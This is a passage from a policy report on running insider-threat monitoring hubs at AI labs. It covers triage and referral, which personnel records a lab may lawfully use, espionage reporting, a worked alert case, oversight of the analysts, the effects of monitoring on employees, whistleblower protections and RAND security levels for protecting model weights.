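A central analysis hub does not require special software at first. An agency can meet the minimum standard with a working group whose members bring paper files to a meeting, provided they combine the information and analyse it centrally.

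A lab could easily start the same way. The example lab records 90 people in full, which produces about 2,250 false alerts a year. If one analyst closed nine in ten of them alone, four or five a week would remain for a group from security, personnel and legal. The group could discuss most of them at a weekly meeting, but each member would need a deputy on call for urgent cases. A lab that monitored 2,000 people would outgrow this arrangement almost immediately.

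### What happens to an alert

The first step is **triage**, in which an analyst checks that the data are correct and looks for an ordinary explanation, using basic facts such as the person's role and location.

If the concern passes a threshold the hub has set in advance, the hub opens a preliminary **inquiry**. Its own staff or trained investigators from another office may conduct the inquiry. Agencies need written procedures that keep the inquiry within legal limits and avoid spoiling evidence for a later prosecution. The procedures also state what staff must record and who must approve each further step. Most programmes set deadlines.

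The rules for interviews differ between agencies and private labs. Under *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), prosecutors cannot use answers that a public employer obtained by threatening someone's job, so agencies usually explain an interviewee's rights first. A private company can generally dismiss an employee who refuses to answer, and prosecutors can use any answers the employee gives. However, *Garrity* can apply if the government directs the company's inquiry. In *United States v. Connolly* (2019), a federal judge found that the authorities had in effect outsourced an investigation to Deutsche Bank, and applied *Garrity* to a trader's interviews with the bank's lawyers.

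A lab can also hire outside investigators without warning the suspect. The Fair Credit Reporting Act's advance-notice rules do not apply to an investigation of suspected misconduct at work, as long as it does not examine the person's creditworthiness. If the lab dismisses the suspect because of the findings, it must give them a summary but need not name its sources. California's law on investigators' reports makes a similar exception for suspected wrongdoing. These exceptions make background-check law much less of an obstacle to counterintelligence, but only once the lab has a specific suspicion.

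**Referral** means sending the matter to whoever can resolve it. An agency hub sends suspected espionage to the FBI. It sends lesser matters to the agency's security or personnel office, its inspector general, or its employee assistance programme, which offers confidential help with problems such as debt or addiction.

The last stage is **feedback**. The office that received the case reports the outcome to the hub, which can then learn whether its referral was right, correct its triggers and train its analysts.

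### Which personnel records a lab can use

The NITTF lists 15 kinds of useful personnel record. Most are routine, such as job descriptions and travel claims, but the list also includes mental health records and equal opportunity complaints. The task force tells programmes to work with their lawyers on personnel data, so the list alone does not permit them to collect everything on it.

A lab could sort these records, and a few others it holds, into three groups. "Restricted" means analysts can see a record only during a specific inquiry and after a lawyer approves the request.

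| Record | Use in a lab's hub | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Role, team, manager, start and leaving dates | Usable | They explain many odd events and reveal little about private life. |
| System permissions and training | Usable | They show what the person can reach and which rules they know. |
| Badge scans | Usable | They help show whether the person was in the building. |
| Company travel bookings and expenses | Usable | They can confirm a business trip, though not a private one. |
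| Performance reviews, discipline and missed promotions | Restricted | They may suggest a motive, but may also reflect a manager's bias. |
| Lateness and absence | Restricted | The cause may be illness or legally protected leave. |
| Second jobs | Restricted | Work for a competitor is relevant. Most other work is not. |
| Court-ordered deductions from pay | Restricted | Federal law forbids dismissing someone because of deductions for a single debt. |
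| Medical, mental health and addiction treatment records | Unsuitable | Disability and medical privacy laws tightly limit their use. |
| Discrimination and harassment complaints | Unsuitable | Using them could be unlawful retaliation. |
| I-9 forms, which prove the right to work | Unsuitable | Federal law limits their use to immigration enforcement and a few related crimes. |

In California, the lab's privacy notice to employees must cover this use of even the usable records.

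**Medical records.** The Americans with Disabilities Act lets an employer ask current employees only medical questions that relate to the job and are necessary for the business. The employer must keep the answers in a separate, confidential file. Managers may learn about work restrictions or adjustments, first-aid staff may learn what they need for an emergency, and government officials may check compliance. The act makes no exception for insider threat analysts.

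Federal agencies face similar limits under the Rehabilitation Act, although clearance vetting still covers some mental health conditions.

HIPAA, the federal medical privacy law, does not cover the personnel files a company keeps as an employer, but it generally stops the company from using its health plan's records in employment decisions. California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act usually requires an employee's signed permission before an employer can use medical information from a doctor or insurer.

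Relatives' illnesses are also risky to record. A foreign intelligence service might target an engineer with a seriously ill child, so a hub's analysts might want to list employees in that position. But the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act treats a relative's illness as family medical history. It bars employers from using that history in employment decisions and, with narrow exceptions, from seeking it. A better protection is to offer every employee confidential help with medical bills and to tell them whom to call if someone tries to exploit their situation.

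Analysts at the hub can still respond to behaviour without knowing about any diagnosis, for example if an engineer threatens a colleague or tries to disable the logging software.

Title VII forbids employers to retaliate against people who report discrimination. In *Burlington Northern v. White* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the ban covers any action serious enough to discourage a reasonable worker from complaining. Recording an engineer's keystrokes because they had reported harassment could well meet that test. California law goes further for some complaints, including reports of lawbreaking and unequal pay. If the employer punishes the person within 90 days, a court presumes retaliation until the employer offers a legitimate reason.

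The hub should leave out complaints, because a grievance only doubled the chance that an alert was real in the calculation above, and including complaints would put many people with good reasons to complain under suspicion. Leaving them out does lose some information, since resentment motivates some insiders, and the NITTF values personnel data partly because it can reveal disappointed expectations. But it also protects the lab, since an analyst who did not know about a complaint is unlikely to have retaliated for it. Before the lab disciplines anyone, a lawyer outside the hub should check for a recent complaint and make sure that the evidence is strong enough without it.

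A lab should also leave out records from its employee assistance programme. Some agencies have a procedure for overruling an assistance programme director who refuses to release information to the hub. If a lab copied this, employees would have a reason to hide debts or addictions, and hiding them would make those employees easier to blackmail.

### Who runs the hub

| | Government agency | Private lab |
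|---|---|---|
| **Person in charge** | A senior official whom the agency head appoints in writing | The head of security or another senior executive |
| **Reports to** | The agency head | The chief executive, with a separate route to independent board members |
| **Analysts** | Full-time staff, people on loan or part-time liaisons | The same, plus a researcher who can judge whether unusual model work makes sense |
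| **Legal advice** | The general counsel, with privacy and whistleblower protection officials | Employment and privacy lawyers |
| **Investigators** | Agency investigators, the inspector general or the FBI | Company investigators or an outside firm |

Agencies place their hubs in the security office, the counterintelligence office, or a separate office under the senior official. Some mature programmes also keep the hub partly independent of the IT department, because administrators are among the people it monitors. A lab has the same reason to keep its hub partly independent, and its security and IT teams may be the same people.

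Leading labs are hiring specialists for this work. According to Revelio Labs employment data cited in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026), Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence roles in 2026 by mid-November, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI had hired 22, up from nine in 2025, and the chip company Nvidia had hired 16. These figures do not measure the size of any hub, because some of these people track outside attackers.

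Many of the recruits come from government. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and that Anthropic had recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic warned investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there, and that states or competitors might pressure its staff.

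OpenAI's advertisement for a senior investigator describes much of a hub's work. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026) reports that the investigator would combine logs, access records, public information and interviews. The investigator would also work with the personnel, legal and IT teams and, if necessary, the police or FBI. The job requires at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance, and pays $230,400 to $500,000 before shares and bonuses. In early 2024, OpenAI asked for only three years' experience for a similar but more junior role.

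Former intelligence officers know how foreign services recruit people and may have trusted contacts in government, but they no longer have the government's powers. A clearance could let an investigator receive a classified warning if an agency chose to share one, but it would not let them search government files on a colleague. They may also need training in employment law, because some of the records they used in government are ones a private employer should not use.

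They are also expensive. Ma reports that most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000, and quotes a former Secret Service agent who says demand exceeds supply. The earlier estimate of $200,000 per analyst, including benefits, is therefore probably too low for a leading lab. However, a hub does not need a former spy to handle every alert.

A hub cannot easily investigate the chief executive if it answers only to that person. Ma reports that Jensen Huang lost his job as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after admitting an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of spying for China. China denies any espionage, and Nvidia's board does not think the company's secrets were compromised. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, recommends giving other people a way to intervene when an executive won't listen. At a lab, the head of the hub should be able to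 go directly to independent board members, and the chief executive should need the board's agreement to dismiss that person.

### When the evidence points to espionage

Section 811 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1995 (published on govinfo as part of the US Code) requires agency heads to make sure that the FBI learns "immediately" of information from any source indicating that someone has, or may have, disclosed classified information without authorisation to a foreign power or its agent.

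The agency must then consult the FBI about its efforts to find the source, and give FBI investigators access to its staff and records. Once the FBI has opened a full investigation, the two also discuss whether to leave the suspect in place. PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3381* notes that an agency must coordinate with the FBI before doing anything that would alert the suspect. The president can waive these rules in extreme cases.

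Section 811 does not apply to a private lab, and it would not cover commercial model weights anyway, because they are not classified. A lab that also holds classified contracts must report possible espionage at any of its sites to the FBI under the rules for cleared contractors. California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models requires developers to report some safety incidents, but a theft of weights counts only if it causes death or injury. A publicly traded lab may also have to tell investors about a serious theft. Otherwise, a lab can usually decide for itself whether to report, sue or dismiss.

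**Reporting to the FBI** is the only way to use government powers. The FBI can seek search warrants, follow suspects and obtain surveillance orders under foreign intelligence law. But the lab loses control over timing, and a trial could draw attention to its secrets, although judges can keep trade secrets confidential. The government's help may also be limited. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage*, reports that military investigators say they help companies guard against foreign spies, while some executives call the help one-sided. ITIF (2025), a US technology policy think tank, argues that changing priorities at the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security have weakened the government's ability to stop Chinese theft.

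A company can **sue** under the Defend Trade Secrets Act regardless of the FBI's priorities. It can ask a federal court to forbid someone to use or share its secrets, and can claim damages. In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can order officials to seize the stolen material before the suspect knows about the case. A court order is much less useful once a copy of the weights has reached another country. The act also protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to the government or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime, so the hub must not treat these disclosures as theft.

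Dismissal is the fastest option and the most likely to stay private. OpenAI dismissed three researchers after an inquiry into leaks, according to Huxiu. Dismissal ends a person's access but does not recover files or memorised research. A lab that wants to avoid bad publicity might also dismiss a suspected spy without telling the government.

To reduce that temptation, a lab should decide before any case arises which evidence will lead to a report. For example, it could commit to calling the FBI whenever it finds both an unexplained copy of protected weights and signs of contact with a foreign government. It should make that call before interviewing the suspect, who might otherwise destroy evidence or leave the country.

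### One alert from start to finish

In the lab with 3,000 employees, 30 people handle the weight files inside an isolated enclave. One of them, an engineer, sets off the trigger for unusual reading on a Tuesday night.

| Time | What the hub learns | What the hub does |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 21:40 | The engineer's account has read 1.2 terabytes of weights with no registered job. | The night analyst begins triage. |
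| 21:50 | Badge records place the engineer in the enclave. Staff records show a move to the model conversion team nine days ago. | The analyst phones the engineer and their new manager, but neither answers. |
| 22:10 | Nobody has explained the reading. | The system pauses it. |
| Wednesday, 09:00 | A converted copy of the model is in an unapproved folder. The engineer also signed out an encrypted drive last week, and nobody has recorded its return. | A lawyer approves an inquiry, with a deadline of five working days. The lab suspends the engineer's access to the weights. |
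| 11:00 | The company has booked the engineer on a flight to Singapore on Friday. | The hub confirms that the trip is for a conference. |
| 14:00 | The engineer's former manager calls to say that the engineer is "bitter" and needs watching. | The lawyer keeps this out of the file. |
| 16:00 | The new manager says they asked for an urgent conversion by phone. The drive is in the enclave's safe, and its log shows that nobody copied weights to it. | Investigators interview the engineer. |
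| Thursday, 10:00 | The engineer's account matches the logs. They forgot to register the job and saved the copy in the wrong place. | The hub closes the case as a mistake and restores access. |

On Wednesday morning, the hub had records of a late-night copy of the model weights, a missing drive and a foreign trip due in two days. It found an innocent explanation for each without opening a medical or disciplinary record.

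The lawyer excluded the former manager's warning because the engineer had filed a discrimination complaint against that manager three weeks earlier. The analysts did not know about the complaint, but the lab could still have been liable if it had acted on the warning. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable when a supervisor's biased report leads someone else to dismiss an employee. That case concerned discrimination based on military service, but courts have applied its reasoning to other kinds of discrimination. If the manager had described a specific act, such as the engineer offering files to a competitor, the lawyer should have asked the hub to check it independently.

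If the drive had still been missing and the new manager had known nothing about the conversion, the hub should have called the FBI on Wednesday afternoon, before the interview. The lab could have kept the engineer's access suspended, preserved a copy of their laptop and asked for the drive back, but it could not have searched their home or stopped them from boarding Friday's flight.

After closing the case, the security team deletes the misplaced copy and reminds the engineer to register jobs. The hub's analysts also find that the trigger had compared the engineer with their old team, because the hub received staff records only every two weeks. They arrange to receive job changes daily, so the next person who moves teams is less likely to set off the same alert.

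## Overseeing the monitors and protecting employees

A lab's hub holds recordings of employees' screens and typing alongside their personnel records. A thief who broke in would learn a great deal about the lab, and an analyst or manager with legitimate access could misuse the material.

### The recordings and the software as targets

WorkComposer, a commercial product that monitored over 200,000 workers, logs keystrokes and saves an image of each worker's screen every few minutes. Cluley's *21 million employee screenshots leaked in bossware breach blunder* (2025) reports that more than 21 million of these images, along with usernames and device details, were in online storage that anyone could open without a password.

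The company secured the storage after a warning, and there was no indication that criminals had found the images, according to Malwarebytes' *Employee monitoring app exposes users, leaks 21+ million screenshots*. A similar product, WebWork, had earlier leaked more than 13 million screenshots, some containing passwords.

The example lab records 90 people in full, which would produce 21 million screenshots in about 81 working days at one every ten seconds. A foreign intelligence service could use these images to learn which servers hold the weights and which employees have money problems.

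Recordings can also leak inside a company. In April 2026, Meta announced that it would capture US employees' keystrokes, mouse movements, clicks and some screenshots (Roytburg, 2026). Meta wanted the data to train AI models, not for security, but UAM collects much the same data. An engineer then discovered that people across the company could open the data, including private conversations, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta had paused the programme by 22 June (Washenko, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*, 2026).

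Monitoring software is a risk even if nobody steals the recordings. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon sensor. Falcon looks for attacks and, like many UAM sensors, runs with high privileges on each computer. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many organisations had to repair their computers by hand.

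That was an accident, but in July 2021 criminals exploited flaws in Kaseya's remote management software to spread ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. Kaseya estimated that the attack reached about 60 of its direct customers and, through them, up to 1,500 other businesses.

An attacker who took over a lab's monitoring server might be able to run commands on the laptops of the 90 people with the most access. The lab should therefore turn off any remote-control features it doesn't need, require two people to approve changes to the sensor, and try each update on a few machines first. In a weight enclave, the sensor should go through the same testing and signing as any other code.

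### Supervising the analysts

Vetted people with a legitimate reason to use a surveillance system sometimes abuse it. In 2013, the National Security Agency's inspector general told Congress about 12 confirmed cases since 2003 in which people had deliberately misused the agency's interception systems. Several had looked up partners or former partners.

The NITTF describes safeguards that agencies use against this kind of misuse, and a lab could adapt all of them.

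| Safeguard | What agencies do | What a lab could do |
|---|---|---|
| Separate storage | Some keep monitoring data in a private enclave. The data take the highest classification of the material they came from. | Use a store that ordinary administrators cannot open, and protect recordings from the weight enclave as strictly as the enclave itself. |
| Access by need | Only people whom the senior official authorises can see the data. | Let analysts open only the cases they are working on. |
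| Nondisclosure agreements | Programme staff agree to limits on how they use the data and what they reveal about the monitoring. | Use the same agreement, with a clear exception for reporting misuse. |
| Review of analysts | Supervisors, colleagues or outside staff check what analysts have done. | Have someone outside the hub read its search logs. |
| Deletion | Programmes delete sensitive data after a fixed period unless they find a link to a threat. Longer retention may need a senior official's approval. | Delete screens and keystrokes after 90 days unless an open case needs them. |
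| Independent audit | People outside the programme review it and record their findings. | Hire an outside firm that reports to the board. |

A lab should exempt logs of uploads and file transfers from the 90-day limit and keep them much longer than screenshots, because Google's first evidence against Linwei Ding was about 19 months old when the company found it. These logs also reveal less about people's private lives than screenshots do.

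Some agencies audit each other's programmes. Labs probably should not, because a competitor would learn where the other lab keeps its secrets and how it detects theft. The NITTF also reports that lawyers and inspectors who help run a programme stay out of its reviews. Similarly, a lab's audit firm should not have helped choose the software or write the triggers.

The hub needs some independence from the IT department, since administrators can often turn off a sensor or delete its records. IT specialists on loan to smaller agency programmes work under the programme's management and are not allowed to tell their usual colleagues what the monitoring can do.

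A lab could give the hub its own administrators and send copies of all records to a system that the main IT team cannot change. It should also raise an alert when a laptop is online but its sensor has stopped reporting. The hub's administrators need monitoring as well, and someone outside the hub should receive the records of their activity.

Reviewing a small random sample of analysts' searches would miss most misuse. If analysts make 2,000 searches a year and five are improper, a reviewer who checks 100 at random has only about a 23 per cent chance of seeing any of the five.

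A better rule is to require a case number for every search and to review all searches of certain kinds, such as those about another member of the hub, someone in the analyst's family, or a person with no open alert. The reviewer could then check a random sample for improper searches filed under genuine case numbers.

### How much to tell employees

The NITTF advises agencies to classify their monitoring plans, especially the trigger logic, and ideally to let only a few people know all the details. This advice is sound for numerical limits, because an engineer who knew that the example lab's alert fires at one terabyte in 30 days could copy a model slowly enough to avoid it.

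But an agency can be open about the programme while keeping its rules secret. The NITTF also tells agencies to be as transparent with staff as operations allow. Under the Privacy Act, an agency that keeps insider threat records on named people must publish a notice describing the kinds of records, who can receive them, and how the agency stores and disposes of them. Agencies can claim exemptions that protect sensitive details.

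A private lab has stronger reasons to be open about monitoring, because its employees have not chosen a career that involves clearances and inspections, and they can resign. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues) found that workers had better attitudes where monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. Openness may also deter theft, since monitoring can only discourage people who know about it.

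The lab should publish any rule it expects people to follow, such as a ban on uploading work files to personal accounts. It should also explain which systems it records, what it collects, who can see the recordings and what can lead to focused observation. It can keep the thresholds and the exact combinations of signals secret.

An annual summary would let staff judge whether the programme is proportionate. It could include the numbers of alerts, inquiries and people under focused observation, and whether the audit found misuse. Monthly figures would be riskier because, in a group of 90, a rise from zero cases to one might warn a thief that they were being investigated.

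Employees cannot check secret rules, so the outside auditor should read every trigger. For example, a rule that flagged visits to a regulator's website could stay in use for years if only the hub knew about it.

### What monitoring does to employees

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combines 70 samples from 63 studies. Some studies were experiments that switched monitoring on or off, while others compared groups or asked workers how closely their employers monitored them. The results are correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

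| Outcome | Samples | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

These effects are small. A correlation of 0.11 means that monitoring accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in stress. However, the correlation was 0.16 in field studies and zero in laboratory studies, perhaps because a student who spends a few minutes on a task has less at stake than an employee.

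How an employer uses monitoring may matter more. The correlation between monitoring and job satisfaction was −0.31 when the system gave workers feedback and −0.10 when it didn't. The correlation with stress was 0.27 with feedback and about zero without it. Performance targets were also associated with lower satisfaction. A lab should therefore keep security recordings away from the managers who assess people's work, which it may need to do anyway to stay within the purposes stated in its notice.

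Monitoring is sometimes associated with better performance. *The Invisible Eye?* reports two field studies, including one in two call centres, where call quality was better when employers assessed workers more often. But those assessments were meant to improve the calls. Security monitoring is not meant to improve researchers' work, so a lab should not expect it to make them more productive.

The result for counterproductive behaviour is awkward for a security programme because it suggests that monitored people break slightly more rules. It covers mostly self-reported acts, such as wasting work time and mistreating colleagues, and provides little evidence about espionage. Nearly all the samples came from workplaces rather than laboratory experiments, so employers with more misconduct may have monitored more.

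One experiment suggests that monitoring can cause rule-breaking. Chase Thiel and colleagues gave 200 US employees a set of tasks and a chance to cheat, and told half of them they were under electronic surveillance. That half cheated more. The researchers think monitoring made people feel less responsible for their behaviour, and found that fair treatment reduced the effect.

Monitoring aimed at one kind of theft can work, though. Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee studied 392 US restaurants that installed software to detect theft by waiters. Theft fell by about 22 per cent and revenue rose by about 7 per cent. A lab's triggers are more like this software than like general surveillance, but a spy is much harder to deter than a waiter who steals the price of a meal.

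Fewer studies measure trust directly. Jeske and Santuzzi (2015), in *Monitoring what and how*, surveyed 190 student workers and linked close monitoring, such as cameras and recorded chats, to lower job satisfaction and less emotional commitment to the employer. Because the survey was taken at a single point in time, it cannot show that the monitoring came before these attitudes, and student jobs are very different from research careers.

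### Would researchers accept it?

The research applies only loosely to AI labs. Many of the field studies took place in call centres, where the work is highly standardised, and half the studies in the meta-analysis date from 2009 or earlier. AI researchers have more autonomy to lose than call-centre workers. They can also find another employer quickly, while the studies mostly covered people who had stayed in their jobs.

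Meta, which employs many AI researchers, provides more recent evidence. In May 2026, employees put up flyers in several US offices that called the tracking programme an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" and cited their right to organise under labour law (TNW, 2026). Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees* reports that 1,500 people had signed a petition by the time Meta offered pauses and exemptions. The total later passed 1,800. Employees could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes during sensitive tasks, but opponents wanted Meta to scrap the programme.

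Employees were angry partly because they feared that Meta would use the data to build AI that could replace them. Researchers might accept recording in a weight enclave more easily, since they can see what the recording protects. But they would probably share the Meta employees' other worry, that the software could capture passwords, immigration documents and card details.

Resignations could also weaken the lab's security. If full recording raised the yearly resignation rate among the 90 people from 10 to 15 per cent, the lab would lose four or five more of them each year, and each might take memorised research to a competitor. This is another reason to start with a small group and to ask departing staff whether monitoring affected their decision.

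### Whistleblowers in government

The NITTF distinguishes whistleblowing from leaking by whether the information goes to someone legally allowed to receive it. Federal employees can take concerns to their agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog with legal powers to investigate. A separate law lets intelligence staff take an "urgent concern" to Congress through an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. Other laws forbid agencies to retaliate, including by revoking a clearance.

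Most agencies also include whistleblower protections in their insider threat procedures, and the NITTF recommends consulting inspectors general and whistleblower specialists. These safeguards do not prevent every abuse. In 2010 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suspected a leak of companies' confidential information and began recording the computers of scientists who had complained that the agency was approving unsafe medical devices.

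The Food and Drug Administration eventually monitored five scientists. Its software took screenshots, logged keystrokes and captured their messages to lawyers, congressional staff and the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation against federal whistleblowers. A contractor later mistakenly posted about 80,000 pages of this material on a public website. In 2012 the Office of Special Counsel warned agencies not to target communications with it or with inspectors general.

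The FDA may have had a legitimate reason to look for a leak, but the software captured everything the scientists did, including their protected messages.

### What protects a lab employee

California's law on the most advanced AI models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and specifically protects some lab employees. Other state and federal laws cover more people but fewer AI risks.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | To whom |
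|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a covered colleague with power to investigate or fix the problem |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees generally | Suspected lawbreaking | Government bodies, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct it |
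| Federal contractor law, 41 U.S.C. 4712 | Employees of most federal contractors | Matters including a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, or lawbreaking related to a contract | Recipients including Congress, inspectors general and company managers who investigate misconduct |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of publicly traded companies | Suspected securities fraud and some other financial offences | Federal regulators, Congress or a superior |

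SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the information shows such a danger.

If an employee sues and shows that their report contributed to a punishment, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them even without the report. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also offer an anonymous internal reporting process and give the person who made the report monthly updates.

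The main gap in SB 53 is its definition of a covered employee. The law may not protect an engineer who maintains the computing cluster and discovers a dangerous test result, because assessing risk is not part of their job. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

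Section 1102.5 would protect that engineer for reporting a suspected crime, but many AI risks are not illegal. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this complaint in an open letter. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses the letter to argue for a federal law. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover reports of some dangers that break no law. As of August 2026, Congress had not passed it.

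Federal legislation could also reduce the existing protection. A Senate draft from September 2026 would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Those laws might include SB 53, depending on the final wording. Attempts to pass binding AI safeguards had stalled by the end of that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

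### How monitoring could expose a report

Suppose a safety researcher at the example lab suspects that managers left a dangerous test result out of a legally required document. The researcher's behaviour could look a lot like preparation for theft.

| What the researcher does | What the lab could record | Rule that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Reads another team's test results | An entry from the trigger for unrelated searches | Someone outside the hub must approve any closer recording. |
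| Fills in the lab's anonymous reporting form | Every keystroke, with the researcher's name | The form is an excluded channel. |
| Opens the attorney general's complaints page | The address and time of the visit | The exclusion covers metadata as well as content. |
| Speaks to a colleague, who tells a manager | Nothing at first, but the manager asks the hub who opened the results | The hub logs the request and refuses to search without an approved case. |

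A report typed on a fully recorded laptop is anonymous only if the recording stops. A lab that kept recording might not be providing the anonymous process that SB 53 requires. Collecting only metadata would not solve the problem, because an employee's visit to the reporting page at 15:02 could identify them as the author of a report that arrived at 15:10.

**Excluded channels.** The lab's lawyers, not the hub, should keep a short public list of reporting forms and government addresses that the monitoring software does not record. The network team must apply the list to its own logs too. Employees should also be able to file a report from a personal phone, since they may not trust an exclusion they cannot test.

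**Outside approval.** Before the hub starts focused observation of someone, an independent lawyer or a board member's delegate should read the evidence and check whether that person recently made a protected report. The reviewer can know who has made reports without telling the analysts. Approval should expire after a fixed period, such as 14 days, and the hub should have to justify an extension.

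**Logged searches.** Every request to identify the source of a complaint or a leak should be logged and shown to the outside reviewer. The log also protects the lab. If it shows that an approved inquiry into an employee began two weeks before that employee made a report, the lab can more easily prove that the report did not cause the inquiry.

### The security objection

Security staff could reasonably object that a thief will use any channel the lab does not record. An insider might attach secret files to a complaint, or copy documents and claim to be a whistleblower only after getting caught. Waiting for a lawyer's approval could also give the thief time to finish.

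The first risk is small if the list contains only the lab's own form and official government addresses. Secrets sent to the California attorney general would reach a rival only if someone there leaked them or an attacker had broken in. The lab can also limit the size of submissions to its own form. If the limit were one megabyte, sending two terabytes of weights would take two million reports.

An exclusion for "any lawyer" would be much more dangerous, because a foreign intelligence service could set up a fake law firm website. The lab should let people contact lawyers from their own phones and keep its existing rule against using legal messages it captures by accident.

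The exclusions should apply only to the act of reporting. File tracking would still cover the weights, and the export trigger would still block an unapproved transfer to a personal account. If the researcher copied 5,000 unrelated design documents along with one test result, the lab could investigate the copying. The independent approver would have to judge how many of the files the researcher needed for the report, which may be difficult when the researcher took extra files as evidence.

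The lab can pause a suspicious transfer immediately, without approval, because pausing stops an action without recording more about a person. If analysts need to begin focused observation at night and cannot reach the approver, they could start observing and seek approval within 24 hours. If the approver refused, the hub would delete the additional recordings, and the reviewer would check that nobody had used them.

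## Choosing practices for each security level

The example lab has decided whom to record, who reads the recordings and who checks the readers. How much it should monitor also depends on whom it wants to stop. A lab worried about a disgruntled engineer (SL3) can monitor much less than agencies do. A lab worried about state intelligence services' standard operations (SL4) or top-priority operations (SL5) has to monitor more, and its researchers will notice the extra monitoring.

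### What RAND recommends for weights

RAND lists controls for each level, and each level includes everything below it. These are the main ones that concern insiders:

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | Background checks for everyone, and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights | A programme equal to the government's National Insider Threat Policy, and a stricter one for people with direct access to the weights | Physical protection and counterintelligence support for key staff |
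| **Access** | At most 100 people run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 can copy them | No one person or pair can enter the protected area without further approval | Nobody works with the system alone |
| **Monitoring** | Staff review a sample of sensitive interactions, and software looks for anomalies | Any communication that doesn't match a known use raises an alert, and hardware prevents anyone from editing the logs | Staff inspect devices for tampering, for example every week |
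| **Outbound data** | One of three permitted interfaces limits output to about 1 per cent of the weights' size a year | Hardware limits all connections together to about 5 per cent a year | At most 50 gigabytes a month leave the isolated network |

The SL3 list includes monitoring what people do with the weights, but not keystroke recording or screen capture. RAND wants employees to know about the monitoring because that may deter theft. The government's insider threat policy, which includes UAM, first appears at SL4. A lab could therefore reach SL3 with good logs, a few triggers and background checks. The example lab's full recording of 90 people suits SL4 better.

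RAND applies the SL4 programme to everyone who can use the lab's internal network or code, which at most labs means nearly all staff. A literal reading could mean recording 3,000 people. But the government's standards require monitoring only on classified networks, and a lab can reasonably treat the systems that hold its model weights as the equivalent.

The stricter SL4 programme follows the Personnel Reliability Program, which the US military uses for people who work with nuclear weapons. That programme reviews medical records and keeps assessing each person's fitness for the job. Disability law would prevent a lab from copying much of the medical part. RAND also wants some SL4 monitoring systems to be invisible to most employees. A lab can hide how these systems work, but in California it must disclose what kinds of data they collect.

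RAND's access limits would require changes at the example lab. The lab has 30 people who handle the weight files, but RAND would let only 20 of them make copies. Its 60 administrators could give themselves access, which brings the number of people with possible direct access to 90, above the limit of 50. The lab would need to take that power away from at least 40 administrators, for example by requiring a second person's approval. If the 120 researchers on the restricted interface can run their own code there, 20 of them would have to move to a simpler interface.

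For SL3, RAND also recommends a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of all staff, whichever is more, so a lab of 3,000 would need 150. Most of them would work on software, networks and buildings, and only a few on monitoring employees.

Some of the best SL3 measures, such as teaching staff what to report, need no software. RAND cites a Defense Department study which found that, in almost 40 per cent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking information, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. The study covers only people who were caught, and hindsight may have sharpened some memories, but the training costs little.

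### Research secrets require wider monitoring

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) for research secrets. These levels correspond to the same five kinds of attacker, and each builds on the matching level for weights. A lab that protects its weights at SL4 might keep its research at ISL2, where teams share sensitive work only with people who need it and follow a set procedure when someone leaves.

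At ISL3, a lab divides its research into formal compartments, each with a codeword and its own confidentiality agreement. It labels sensitive files, blocks personal devices and USB drives, and monitors information that moves between compartments. It also builds baselines of normal behaviour for the people and accounts involved. The "screen-capture controls" at this level stop employees from taking screenshots rather than record their screens.

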